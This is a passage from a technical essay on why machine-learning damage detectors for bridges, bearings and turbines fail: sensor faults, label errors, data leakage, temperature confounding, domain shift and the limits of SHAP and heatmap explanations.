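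Windmann and colleagues measured how such faults affect forecasts for a real wind turbine. The models used the last 96 hours of data from 65 channels to predict the turbine's power over the next six hours. The simulated faults ranged from mild to severe and affected up to half of the continuous channels, except for missing data, which affected up to all of them. On clean data, the ModernTCN network had the lowest error, 0.336, compared with 0.346 for the GRU network. Under each network's worst fault, the order reversed, with errors of 0.397 for ModernTCN and 0.368 for GRU. The order also reversed with the two other seeds. ModernTCN's error under its worst fault was higher than the 0.389 obtained by repeating the last power reading when the sensors work.

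These faults were artificial and applied one at a time. The results show that a model can be sensitive to faults, but not how often sensors on a real turbine fail. Training on simulated faults did not reliably reduce this sensitivity either. On the turbine, it lowered the models' average sensitivity with two of the three seeds and raised it with the third.

An ordinary test can miss a sensor problem in two ways. If the sensors all worked while the data were collected, the test contains no faults. If a gauge read 10% too high throughout, the training and test records share the error, so the model's predictions match the test records but are also 10% too high.

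The best check is to compare sensors that should agree. Marafini and colleagues provide both deflections and accelerations for their beam. A loss of stiffness changes both, whereas an accelerometer fault affects only the accelerations. If the measured frequency falls but the deflection at the same load and temperature stays the same, the engineer should suspect the accelerometer. On the Vänersborg Bridge, readings from two neighbouring strain gauges jumped during the same opening, so a fault in a single gauge was unlikely to be the cause. A fault in shared wiring or recording equipment could still have affected both.

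Careless data cleaning can remove evidence of damage. Cicirello recommends removing outliers, meaning unwanted values that do not fit the dataset, before training, but damage can also produce outliers. A program that automatically deleted sudden jumps could have deleted the clearest sign of the Vänersborg fracture. It is safer to mark unusual readings and keep them until someone has found the cause.

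Machines that regulate themselves are harder to check. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) cites research on heating and ventilation in which a control loop can mask a sensor fault or shift its effects elsewhere. If a thermometer reads two degrees too high, the controller cools the room to two degrees below the target, and the temperature record looks normal. The fault shows up only in the energy bill or in complaints about the cold. A second thermometer outside the loop would expose it.

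Labels can be wrong even when every sensor works. If inspectors find damage late, as may have happened on the cable-stayed bridge in China, and an engineer labels all the earlier records as sound, the model will learn to treat damage as normal. The test labels contain the same mistake, so the model scores well for repeating it. Random mistakes lower a good model's score instead. If one label in ten is wrong in a test with two possible answers, even a perfect detector scores only about 90%. Engineers can look for both kinds of mistake by having a second inspector label a sample of the records independently, and by checking whether the readings changed before the labelled date of the damage.

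Some labels are conventions rather than measurements. Nobody measured damage in the bearing dataset during the run, so Shamim and colleagues assigned the first 55% of it to one condition, the next 25% to another and the rest to a third. A network that learned these labels perfectly would have learned how much of the run had passed, which may not correspond to wear. On the hydraulic rig, the cooler's condition was measured, and the network classified it consistently. The rig's remaining life was a weighted sum of four component conditions, with weights the researchers chose by judgement, and the results for it varied wildly. Shamim and colleagues suspect that the way this label was constructed is connected to the variation, but they call this a hypothesis. The engine labels were also constructed, yet the engine results were stable.

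### When the measurements contain no information about damage

A sensor can work perfectly and still be useless for a particular task. Fink, Wang and colleagues (2020) note in *Potential, Challenges and Future Directions for Deep Learning*, a review with co-authors from Airbus, Alstom and Dutch Railways, that different faults affect different signals, so not every signal carries information about a given fault. The most common gap is that the recorded data contain no examples of damage.

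Collecting more of the same data does not fill this gap. Suppose a strain reading follows the formula

reading = a × load + b × crack depth

As long as the bridge is sound, the crack depth is zero, so b has no effect on the predicted reading or the training loss. Every value of b fits equally well, however many records the engineer has. Four times as many independent records would halve the random error in a, but b would remain completely unknown. The two curves had the same problem because the added term was zero at every load the engineer had tried.

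Records of a sound structure are still useful for learning what is normal. Marafini and colleagues provide 26,280 hourly records of their undamaged beam, in which changes in load and temperature alone shift the natural frequency by several percent. An engineer can use these records to set an alarm threshold and estimate the rate of false alarms but, as at Vänersborg, cannot use them to estimate how often the detector would miss damage.

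Vibration records can also lack the information needed to detect a change in a natural frequency because nothing has made the structure vibrate at about that frequency. In the simulated beam, people cause vibration at 1.2 to 4.8 Hz and traffic causes it at 7 to 15 Hz. A structure with a natural frequency of 6 Hz would receive little energy at that frequency from either source, and its response could disappear in the sensor noise. Longer recording would improve this slowly, if at all. It would not help a sensor at a point that stays still when the structure vibrates at that frequency.

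An engineer can check for this by looking for a peak above the noise at the expected frequency. If there is none, using a heavier vehicle or a mechanical shaker, or moving the sensor, may produce one. A more direct check is to make a known, harmless change to the structure and see whether the detector responds. In the model of a weight on a spring, adding 2% to the mass lowers the natural frequency by about 1%, as much as a 2% loss of stiffness would. If a detector doesn't respond to a parked lorry that has this effect, the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that the stiffness is intact. A detector that does respond to the lorry may still miss a crack, because a crack may have a much more local effect.

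### How hard it is to find the cause

The difficulty is that one symptom can have several causes:

| What the engineer finds | What could cause it |
|---|---|
| The training error stays high | The model is too simple, training is stuck or stopped too soon, labels are wrong, or the inputs contain too little information |
| The training error is low but the test error is high | The model has overfitted, or the test records come from different conditions |
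| Retrained models agree on the test but disagree under stress | The data leave the model's behaviour in those conditions undetermined |
| Retrained models all make the same mistake in use | A sensor fault, wrong labels or a misleading correlation affected all of them |

Five training runs were enough to show that the bearing classifier was unreliable, and the learning curves showed overfitting. But Shamim and colleagues, who had all the data and code, still name several possible contributors: too few independent records, a stopping rule that ignored classification, and constructed labels. Separating their effects would require changing one at a time and retraining.

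Training the network several times with different random seeds seldom takes too long. Reduced versions took between 85 and 129 seconds to train on the engine data, so five runs would take about ten minutes. Access is more of a problem, because an owner who buys a finished monitoring system may have neither the training records nor the code. The owner can still ask the supplier for the results from several seeds and for tests with simulated sensor faults.

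None of these checks requires reading the model's parameters. Cicirello is right that the cause of a black-box failure may be hard to identify immediately, but an engineer can often narrow it down by experimenting with the training and the data. Such experiments are limited by what people think to test. For example, Windmann and colleagues found that PatchTST was sensitive to spikes because they had included spikes among the faults they tested.

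Some possible reasons why Yan's detector missed the Vänersborg fracture are easy to rule out. The detector uses principal component analysis, which has an exact solution, so it cannot have been stuck in a local minimum. More vibration records from the undamaged bridge would probably not have helped much. The remaining possible causes are unsuitable settings and accelerometer data that contain too little information about a crack in one member. Applying the same method to the strain-gauge data would help to distinguish between them. If it detected the fracture, the accelerometer data would be the more likely cause, and if it missed the fracture again, the method or its settings would be.

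## Failures caused by misleading correlations and confounding

A model can fail even when training has gone well and every sensor has worked, because the model learns to use anything in the inputs that correlates with the right answer, whether or not it is related to damage. This leads to the last two of Cicirello's four causes of black-box failure, misleading correlations and confounding. A misleading correlation may exist only in the dataset, whereas a confounder such as temperature affects the measurements themselves.

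Misleading correlations and confounding need different remedies. Suppose a laboratory recorded all its faulty bearings on a motor that hums and all its healthy ones on a quiet motor. A detector trained on these recordings may respond to the hum, which an engineer could filter out safely because it is unrelated to the faults. Temperature is harder to deal with because warm weather and damage can both lower a bridge's natural frequency. Discarding the frequency would also discard evidence of damage, so an engineer has to work out how much of each change comes from the weather.

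### Recognising the bearing instead of the fault

A ball bearing has an inner ring, an outer ring and a set of balls that roll between them. A pit in any of these causes a small impact each time another surface rolls over it, and an accelerometer on the machine picks up the vibration. Researchers often train fault detectors on recordings from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU). According to *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024), the experimenters used electric sparks to cut pits of set sizes into bearings, put the bearings into a motor, and recorded about ten seconds of vibration at each of four loads. Each combination of fault type, pit size and position in the motor comes from a single bearing, and all the healthy recordings come from one pair of bearings.

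Every bearing also has small irregularities of its own, which can give all its recordings a common signature. If recordings of one bearing appear in both the training and the test data, a model can score well by memorising, which means recognising the bearing and repeating its training label. This does not help once the bearing has been replaced. Memorising is a form of data leakage, a flaw in collecting or splitting data that lets a model score well on a test through information it will not have in use.

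*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways this happens. Some researchers cut one recording into short pieces and divide the pieces between the training and test data. Others keep each recording whole but split the recordings by operating condition, for example by training on three motor loads and testing on the fourth. With a split by load, the training data still includes recordings of every test bearing, so the test is less strict than the unseen load makes it look.

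Vieira and colleagues simulated 48 bearings, half of them faulty, to show how far memorising can raise a score. Each bearing has 40 samples of 51 numbers. Three of the numbers carry information about the fault. They average 0 in a healthy bearing and 1.5 in a faulty one, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Each of the other 48 numbers belongs to one bearing. It averages 8 for that bearing, with the same noise, and indicates only which bearing the sample came from.

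Because they had built the data themselves, they could calculate the highest accuracy any model can reach from the fault information. The best rule is to average the three informative numbers and call the bearing faulty if the average is above 0.75, halfway between the means of 0 and 1.5. Averaging three numbers reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√3, or about 0.58, so the threshold is about 1.3 standard deviations from each mean. With normally distributed noise, this rule is correct 90.3% of the time. A model that clearly beats 90.3% must therefore be using the identity of the bearing.

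They trained two simple models on these data. Logistic regression multiplies each of the 51 numbers by a weight and adds the results, while the decision tree could apply at most three tests in a row, each to a single number. On new samples from the training bearings, logistic regression exceeded the 90.3% ceiling and looked like the better model. On samples from other bearings, the tree did better whenever the training data included at least four bearings. A tree of that size can use at most seven of the 51 numbers, so it cannot memorise many bearings.

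Both models are easy to read. An engineer who looked at the weights in the logistic regression could have seen that it relied on numbers that identify bearings, but only because Vieira and colleagues knew what each number stood for. A neural network that works from raw vibration forms its own features, which nobody labels, so the engineer has to test it on other bearings to detect memorising.

### One trained model, two sets of bearings

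Rosa and colleagues cite an earlier study of the Case Western data in which networks classified 95% of the test recordings correctly when the researchers split the data by load, but 53% when they split it by pit size, which keeps the faulty test bearings out of the training data. However, reserving some bearings for the test set also leaves fewer for training, which could lower the score even if no model had memorised anything.

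Vieira and colleagues removed this doubt by keeping the trained model fixed and changing only the test recordings. In the Case Western experiment, they trained a network on just three recordings, one each of an inner-ring, an outer-ring and a ball fault, all with the same pit size and motor load. They then tested it on the same three bearings at the other loads, and separately on bearings with other pit sizes. They repeated this for all twelve combinations of pit size and load.

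Their score is the macro AUROC, which is not the same as accuracy. For one type of fault, the AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen recording with that fault than to one without it. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. The macro AUROC is the average over the fault types. When the network received the frequency content of the vibration as its input, it scored 99.96% on the bearings from its training data and 64.34% on the others. Experiments on data from two other universities gave these results for the same kind of input:

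| Data | Other bearings | Training bearings in other conditions | Unused parts of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western | 64.34% | 99.96% | 100.00% |
| Paderborn | 61.25% | 92.27% | 100.00% |
| Ottawa | 90.21% | 94.15% | 100.00% |

Memorising may not explain the whole fall on the Case Western data. The other bearings also had pits of a different size. A model that had learned genuine signs of a small pit might still miss a large one. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the university made only one bearing for each fault type and size at each position. The simulated bearings do not have this problem. Training on a single bearing for each fault is an extreme case. In a separate experiment with twelve faulty bearings in the training data, the same type of network scored 70.90% on new bearings.

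The smaller difference at Ottawa has two likely reasons. In the second test, only the recordings of severe faults came from training bearings, so the leak was partial. The Ottawa experimenters also recorded each bearing both when it was healthy and after it was damaged, so recognising a bearing is not enough to determine whether it is faulty.

### What published scores are worth

Vieira and colleagues also checked how researchers had split their data in 18 papers from 2025, ten picked at random from one journal and eight taken from elsewhere. Eight papers split the recordings at random, nine split them by operating condition, and one did not explain its method. The 17 that explained their method all reported results above 97%, and five reported 100%. The sample is small and was not drawn at random from the whole field, but the finding agrees with an earlier review of 55 papers from 2020 to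 2024, in which only six used a rigorous split.

Leakage can also lead an engineer to choose the wrong model. With the Case Western bearings properly separated between training and testing, a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, scored 85.06%, while the best version of the network scored 74.51%. The forest's inputs included the strength of the vibration at frequencies that engineers calculate from the shaft speed and bearing geometry. On the Ottawa data, the network scored 93.12% and the forest 85.58%. A test on memorised bearings, where nearly every model scores 100%, would have hidden both differences.

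The original paper on the Paderborn data reported 98.3% accuracy with separate bearings for training and testing, but Vieira and colleagues could not obtain similar results.

The same weakness may affect bridge monitoring. Yan randomly split the one-minute windows of data from the undamaged Vänersborg Bridge into training and test sets, so both sets could include windows from the same bridge opening. The 4% false alarm rate in that test may be lower than the owner would see on a new day with different weather and traffic.

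### Splitting data by component, and its limits

The remedy is to put all the recordings of each bearing in either the training data or the test data. This is enough if the owner will use the model only on replacement bearings in a machine whose data it was trained on. If the owner wants to use the model on other machines, Vieira and colleagues recommend separating whole machines.

Factories often file their data by sensor without recording which bearing was in place. An engineer can then put different sensors in the training and test sets, but a sensor may also pick up vibration from the bearing next to it, so it is safer to keep neighbouring sensors in the same set. The owner of a single bridge can only split the data by time, for example by training on one year and testing on the next, which tests the model in new weather but not on another bridge.

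Separating components also uses up scarce data. Vieira and colleagues varied the number of training bearings while keeping the total number of training samples about the same, and scores rose with the number of bearings. Longer recordings of the same few bearings are therefore a poor substitute for more bearings. Healthy bearings are especially scarce in the Case Western data, which contain only one healthy pair, too few to estimate how often a detector would raise a false alarm on other healthy bearings.

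Even a proper split does not remove every misleading correlation. If all the faulty recordings contain electrical interference that the healthy ones lack, the interference will appear in both the training and the test data, however carefully the engineer separates the bearings. The engineer can detect this only by knowing how the laboratory collected the data or by testing the model on recordings from another laboratory.

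### Why temperature changes a bridge's natural frequencies

Temperature changes a bridge's natural frequencies by changing its stiffness. Steel and concrete become slightly less stiff as they warm. The deck also expands and may press harder against its supports, which changes how firmly they hold it. On one highway overpass, the frequencies changed between seasons and one lengthwise vibration disappeared, which *Tracking the normal modes of an overpass highway bridge* (2025) attributes to expansion of the deck.

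The same paper also cites studies of tall concrete buildings in which the frequencies rose with temperature instead of falling. Expansion closes cracks in the concrete, which stiffens the building, and this can outweigh the softening of the material. An engineer therefore cannot simply copy a temperature correction from one structure to another.

An invented example shows the trouble this causes. Suppose a healthy bridge has a natural frequency of 4.00 Hz in winter, at 0°C, and 3.90 Hz in summer, at 25°C. Damage lowers either value by 0.04 Hz. A developer has healthy records from winter (4.00 Hz) and damaged records from summer (3.86 Hz), and the training program sets the alarm threshold at 3.95 Hz. The detector makes no mistakes on these records, or on any test records from the same two periods. In use it does much worse:

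| | Winter | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 4.00 Hz, no alarm (correct) | 3.90 Hz, false alarm |
| Damaged | 3.96 Hz, no alarm (missed damage) | 3.86 Hz, alarm (correct) |

If the four situations are equally common, the detector is right half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin.

Both of Cicirello's causes apply here. The effect of temperature on the frequency is real, but the link between summer and damage comes only from the timing of data collection. The developer could remove that link by adding healthy summer records and damaged winter records. A threshold on frequency would still be unreliable, because the healthy summer reading lies between the two damaged ones. Any single threshold misclassifies at least one of the four situations, so the detector also needs temperature as an input.

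Confounding affects physics-based models as well as data-driven ones. An engineer who models the bridge as a weight on a spring and leaves out temperature would calculate a 5% loss of stiffness every summer, although the damage reduces stiffness by only 2%. The calculated stiffness has a physical meaning, so the engineer would find it odd that the bridge got better every winter. But the owner of a black-box detector could also become suspicious if its alarms started every summer and stopped every autumn, even without knowing anything about its parameters.

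### The Z24 bridge

Weather affected the vibration of the Z24, a Swiss concrete bridge that researchers deliberately damaged before its demolition, more than the damage did. Peeters (2001), in *One year monitoring of the Z24-Bridge environmental effects versus damage events*, describes the problem as separating abnormal changes in vibration from normal ones, and names temperature as the most important cause of the normal ones. The air temperature ranged from −9°C to 36°C during that year. Gowdridge, Dervilis and Worden (2022), in *On topological data analysis for structural dynamics*, estimate that temperature changed the bridge's natural frequencies by about 30% and damage changed them by about 7%. They conclude that the size of a frequency change is a poor indicator of damage to the bridge.

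They tried comparing patterns instead. Each record contains four natural frequencies, so they treated it as a point in four-dimensional space. They sorted the points into freezing, cold, warm and damaged groups and measured how much the groups' shapes differ. After dividing each group's total difference by its number of records, they found that the damaged group stood out most, with 0.129 against 0.095 for the freezing group.

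This evidence is weaker than it looks. The damaged group has only 457 records, the fewest of the four, and dividing by a small number gives a large result. Before the division, the damaged cloud's difference from the cold cloud was 5.35, smaller than the freezing cloud's 9.39. Gowdridge and colleagues also knew which records came from the damaged bridge when they formed the groups, whereas a bridge owner would be trying to find that out.

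The Z24 records also include no data from the damaged bridge in frost, because the researchers damaged it in late summer. A detector can therefore score well on the whole dataset even though nobody knows whether it would detect damage in freezing weather.

### Subtracting the effect of temperature

If the engineer has measured the temperature, the usual remedy is to predict what the healthy bridge should read at that temperature and subtract the prediction from the actual reading. In the invented example, the frequency of the healthy bridge falls by 0.10 Hz over 25 degrees, so the prediction is

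expected frequency = 4.00 − 0.004 × temperature

A healthy bridge then gives a difference of zero in both seasons, and a damaged one gives −0.04 Hz. An alarm threshold of −0.02 Hz classifies all four cases correctly.

The engineer can find this line only from healthy records at different temperatures. The developer's original data contain only healthy winter records and damaged summer ones, so the best-fitting line would fall by 0.14 Hz over the 25 degrees. This drop would combine the effects of damage and temperature, and the difference would be zero for the damaged bridge in summer. Measuring a confounder therefore does not help if it always changes together with the damage in the training data.

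The thermometer also has to be in the right place. A thick concrete deck changes temperature more slowly than the air around it. If the air is 5 degrees colder than the deck, a correction that uses the air temperature is wrong by 0.02 Hz, which is enough to put a healthy bridge at the alarm threshold. Wittenberg, Mendler and colleagues (2024), in *Covariate-Adjusted Functional Data Analysis for Structural Health Monitoring*, consider it reasonable to use the current reading when a sensor measures the temperature of the material, but allow for a delayed effect when it measures air temperature.

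One method, applied to KW51, the Belgian railway bridge on which Yan tested the vibration detector, describes each day's frequencies as a recurring daily pattern plus a smooth curve that depends on the steel temperature. It then monitors what is left over. These left-over values are not independent, because a slightly high value in one hour tends to be followed by another in the next. An alarm rule that treats them as independent produces too many false alarms.

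A correction for temperature may also remove some of the signal of damage, and an engineer can check for this by making a known change to the structure. Researchers did this on the Vahrendorfer Stadtweg bridge, a 50-metre concrete bridge over a motorway in Hamburg, by placing heavy bags at midspan in February and March 2024. *Feature Reconstruction and Monitoring of Load Test Data under Varying Environmental Conditions* (2026) uses readings from six strain sensors to show that the effect of temperature can be removed while the bags remain detectable. The loaded records come from only one month of the year, so the test does not show whether the correction also works in summer.

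### What happens below freezing

A straight line often describes the effect of temperature on a bridge fairly well above 0°C, but it can fail badly in frost. Water in the ballast, the bed of stones under the rails, freezes into a solid layer that stiffens the bridge. *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring* describes a laboratory experiment that imitated this sharp rise in stiffness by soaking a sheet of fabric on the deck of a model bridge and freezing it.

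Suppose that frost raises the invented bridge's frequency by 0.06 Hz at −10°C. The line predicts 4.04 Hz, but the healthy bridge vibrates at 4.10 Hz and the damaged one at 4.06 Hz. The damaged bridge is above the predicted frequency, so the detector raises no alarm. If the engineer had set the detector to react to unusually high readings as well, it would have raised a false alarm on the healthy bridge.

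Frost causes this kind of false alarm on the KW51 bridge. In *Covariate-Dependent Functional Principal Component Analysis for SHM*, Wittenberg, Maes and colleagues (2026) studied one of the bridge's natural frequencies over more than three years after engineers strengthened it. A curve relating the frequency to temperature, steepest in the cold, explained about 80% of the variation. The remaining scatter was larger in cold weather, so a fixed alarm threshold that suits mild days is too strict on cold ones.

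The 2026 method allows for this by comparing each day's deviation with the scatter that is normal at that temperature. To test it, the researchers used a period in May 2021 when workers replaced some of the rails. For several days, new rails lay on the bridge beside the old ones and added about 120 kg per metre. These are the alarms from the 2024 method and the new one:

| | 2024 method | 2026 method |
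|---|---|---|
| Training period (to March 2021) | 17 alarms, 14 of them at 2°C or below | 1 alarm |
| Rail works (18–27 May 2021) | none | 1 alarm, on the last day |
| Two days after the works | none | 2 alarms |
| Rest of the monitoring period (to September 2022) | 5 alarms, 3 of them near freezing | 5 alarms in milder weather |

The new method detected the works, but not until nine days after the rails had arrived. Its success against false alarms is less certain, because the large improvement is in the training period, on the same records that the researchers had used to fit the method. Excluding the works and the two days after them, each method raised five alarms during the monitoring period, and Wittenberg and colleagues consider the new method's five to be probably false. They had set both methods to give about one false alarm in 500 days, and the monitoring period lasted about 550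 days. They also changed how they calculated the alarm threshold, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from allowing for scatter that depends on temperature.

Temperature and humidity can also change how strongly natural frequencies correlate with each other. *Higher-Order Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring* (Neumann, Wittenberg and Gertheiss, 2026) examines eight natural frequencies of KW51 from before the strengthening. Pairs of frequencies were most strongly correlated in cold, humid weather and least in warm, dry weather. This affects the many detectors that flag unusual combinations of frequencies. If two frequencies normally rise and fall together in frost but vary separately in summer, a rise in only one of them is suspicious in frost but ordinary in summer. Subtracting only the expected value of each frequency does not correct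 for this.

Neumann and colleagues estimated these correlations in two ways, by averaging over records from similar weather and by using a random forest. In simulations, averaging was more accurate, but its error grew when they added irrelevant measurements, which they liken to readings from defective sensors at a house a few kilometres away. The random forest's error was higher but stayed almost constant. Engineers who use averaging should therefore not add every available weather reading in the hope of catching all the confounders. Neither method can compensate much for the shortage of data from below freezing, where the estimates for KW51 are least certain. Neumann and colleagues also only estimated the correlations, so they did not show that accounting for them would improve damage detection.

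### When nobody has measured the confounder

Engineers without temperature records can use the calendar instead. The 2024 method of Wittenberg and colleagues can learn a typical pattern for the time of day and year and subtract that. This works as long as the weather is typical. On an unusually warm winter day of 12.5°C, the healthy bridge in the example reads 3.95 Hz, 0.05 Hz below the winter value, and so looks worse than real damage.

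Another approach uses several frequencies at once. Temperature usually affects many of them together, so the engineer can use principal component analysis to find the largest common movements, assume that they come from the weather, and monitor only what remains. If warm weather lowers two frequencies by 2.5% each and a crack lowers only the first by 1%, the difference between the two changes reveals the crack without a temperature measurement. But if the crack lowers both frequencies by 1%, the engineer removes its effect along with that of the weather.

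Nobody can tell from the frequencies alone which of these cases applies. An engineer who understands the structure may be able to tell by calculating how a likely crack would affect each frequency. Even a cheap temperature sensor is better where one can still be fitted, though it cannot supply the missing temperature records from earlier years.

### Moving a model to another structure

Domain shift is a difference in distribution between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A cold winter or a new sensor can cause it. The shift is usually largest when an owner moves a model to another bridge, which is tempting because few bridges have damage records of their own.

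*Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* (Zhang and Liang, 2025) reviews 68 studies of methods for reducing domain shift. It cites a theoretical result that when a model trained on one structure is applied to another, its error on the new structure is at most the sum of three parts: its error on the old structure, the difference between the two sets of measurements, and a term that reflects how differently measurements relate to damage on the two structures. More data from the old structure can reduce only the first part.

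Most of the methods work on the second part by transforming the data so that records from the two bridges look alike. The simplest methods match the averages. More elaborate ones train one network to identify which bridge a record came from and another to transform the data so that the first network fails. Zhang and Liang warn that making the data too similar can hide slight damage. They also warn of negative transfer, in which data from a dissimilar structure make the model worse.

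Matching the average frequencies of two bridges can hide damage. Suppose the new bridge would have a frequency of 5.00 Hz if healthy, but it was already damaged when monitoring began, so its readings average 4.95 Hz. An engineer who matches this average to the old bridge's healthy 4.00 Hz subtracts 0.95 Hz from every reading. The detector then receives readings that average 4.00 Hz and raises no alarm. Only an inspection or other independent evidence of the new bridge's condition could show that the two averages should not have matched.

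A physics-based model can help with the transfer, because its parameters refer to parts of the structure. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Real-Time Damage Assessment of Bridge Networks* (2025) uses a week of recordings from the Méndez-Núñez Bridge in October 2023. The researchers lowered the recorded frequencies to imitate damage, then used the results to estimate the stiffness of each region of the bridge. The simulated damage was clearly distinguishable from the daily effects of temperature and appeared in the correct regions, although one week in October includes neither summer heat nor hard frost. Similar losses of stiffness appeared in the matching regions on the opposite side of the bridge, where there was no damage. Natural frequencies cannot show which side is damaged, because a symmetrical bridge has the same frequencies whichever of two matching parts is weaker, so an inspector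 would have to look at both.

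## What post-hoc explanations reveal about a black-box model

When engineers cannot follow how a model works, they can apply a second method after training to produce a post-hoc explanation. This explanation often consists of attributions, which score how much each input contributed to one prediction. If attributions showed that a damage detector responds mainly to a motor's hum, its developer would have a good clue to why it fails. Attributions restore interpretability in Cicirello's sense only to the extent that they provide such clues and engineers can rely on them.

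### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a game among cooperating players. The players are now the model's inputs. The winnings are the difference between the model's output and its output for a baseline, such as the average reading of every sensor. The program starts with all inputs at the baseline, switches them to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. The change can depend on the order, so the score of an input is its average over all possible orders. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the score of input i as

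φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that does not contain i. There are d inputs, |S| of them in the group, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i in a random order. The second is the change in output when input i is also given its actual value. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output.

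Twenty inputs can form more than a million groups, so programs usually estimate the scores from a sample of them. A faster method gives exact scores for decision trees and forests.

The choice of baseline can change how much an explanation attributes to each input. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Each input scores ½ against a baseline of (0, 0), while against (1, 0) the first scores 0 and the second scores 1. Both sets of scores are correct, but they explain the change from different baselines. An engineer who wants to know why an alarm went off today and not yesterday should use yesterday's readings as the baseline.

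### Local surrogates and heatmaps

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the black box near one prediction. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the black box on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, with the closest copies counting most. The weights in the sum are the explanation. Because they describe the approximation and not the black box itself, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) stresses the need to know how closely the two match near that input.

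The result also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose a detector raises an alarm whenever vibration exceeds 10 mm/s, and the current reading is 8. If the altered copies range from 7 to 9, none triggers the alarm and vibration gets a weight of zero. If they range from 4 to 12, some do and the weight is positive.

Heatmaps are common where engineers convert vibration into a spectrogram, an image showing which frequencies occur when, and feed it to a network designed for images. One method, occlusion, blanks out one small patch of the image at a time and colours that patch on the heatmap by how much the output changes. Another, Grad-CAM, uses the network's internal maps, each of which records where in the image one pattern occurs. It calculates how strongly the score for a class such as "outer-ring fault" would rise with each map, weights the maps accordingly and adds them up to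 form the heatmap.

A heatmap can look sensible and still be worthless. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) reproduces an example with two networks for recognising handwritten digits, one trained on correct labels and the other on random ones. Their heatmaps look similar, although the second network had learned nothing about which digit was which. Sarpong and Commey describe a basic check, replacing the network's parameters with random numbers to see whether the heatmap changes. Some methods fail this check, and passing it does not show that a heatmap is useful.

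### Two sensors that always agree

Suppose two strain gauges, a and b, gave equal readings throughout the training data. Then the models 2a and a + b fit the data equally well, and so does 20a − 18b. These are their SHAP scores when both gauges read 3 and the baseline is zero:

| Model | Output | Score of a | Score of b | Output if gauge b fails and reads 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
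| a + b | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 20a − 18b | 6 | 60 | −54 | 60 |

The scores describe the models correctly, because in each row the failure of gauge b changes the output by exactly b's score. The large opposite scores in the last row are a useful warning, because an error of only 0.1 in gauge b would change the output by 1.8.

But the scores don't show which gauge is closer to the damage. Nothing in the data favors one of the three models over the others, so which one the engineer gets depends on chance in training. Someone who saw the scores 6 and 0 and sent an inspector to gauge a would be basing that decision on chance.

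*Accurate predictive model of band gap with selected important features* (2025) reports a case from materials research in which two strongly correlated inputs had high importance and scores of opposite sign. When the researchers removed one, the other fell from third to fifteenth place, and its importance dropped from 0.67 to 0.03.

Another version of SHAP fills in the unknown inputs using what the known inputs imply about them, instead of using baseline values. Since b always equals a, either reading alone implies an output of 6. If the average output is zero, both gauges score 3 in all three models. These scores reflect what the readings have in common, but they give gauge b half the credit in a model that ignores it. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions generally agree only when the inputs are independent, so a report of SHAP scores should name the version.

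The problem is not limited to SHAP. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are collinear, meaning strongly correlated and interchangeable, no ranking can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete. One training run produces a model that relies more on gauge a, and another produces one that relies more on gauge b. A ranking that places one gauge above the other must either change between these models or be wrong about one of them. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68%.

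Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the scores, which gives interchangeable inputs the same score. That suits an engineer who wants to know what the data support. But an engineer investigating a failure needs the scores of the one model that was running, and equal scores would be wrong for 2a. A simpler remedy is to add up the scores of correlated inputs, as *Inference Limits of Routine Cement Characterization for CEM I Performance* (2026) does for related properties of cement. The scores of the two gauges add up to 6 in every model.

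Correlation can also make a working sensor look faulty. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, simulated two correlated sensors, only the second of them faulty, and applied Shapley's formula to a measure of how improbable the readings were. As the second sensor's error grew, the probability of also flagging the first approached one. With a correlation of 0.9 and an average reading from the working sensor, their formula gives that sensor about 40% of the total score when the error is large, because its reading, though normal in itself, is very unlikely alongside the faulty one. Judging each sensor only by its own reading kept such false alarms fairly rare.

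The simpler test isn't always better, though. *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* (Fang and Blum, 2026) used classifiers that also had information about what an anomaly looks like. For two very strongly correlated sensors, the Shapley test made fewer errors than the simpler test when the correlation was positive and more when it was negative. With independent sensors, both tests always gave the same answer, so the Shapley test's extra computation had no benefit.

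### How engineers use the scores

*Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 102 papers on predictive maintenance and found that SHAP was by far the most common explanation method. The review excluded another 34 papers that mentioned an explanation method but showed none of its output. One group in the review used SHAP to find which measurements had led a model to predict faults in gas compressors, then compared the results with the written fault reports. This is a good use of SHAP because the reports provided evidence from outside the model.

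Other researchers draw conclusions directly from the scores. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) presents heatmaps in which a bearing model responds mainly to peaks and fluctuations in the vibration, and concludes that the heatmaps reinforce the model's trustworthiness. But a network that had memorised individual bearings could also respond to peaks, so the heatmaps are weak evidence against memorisation.

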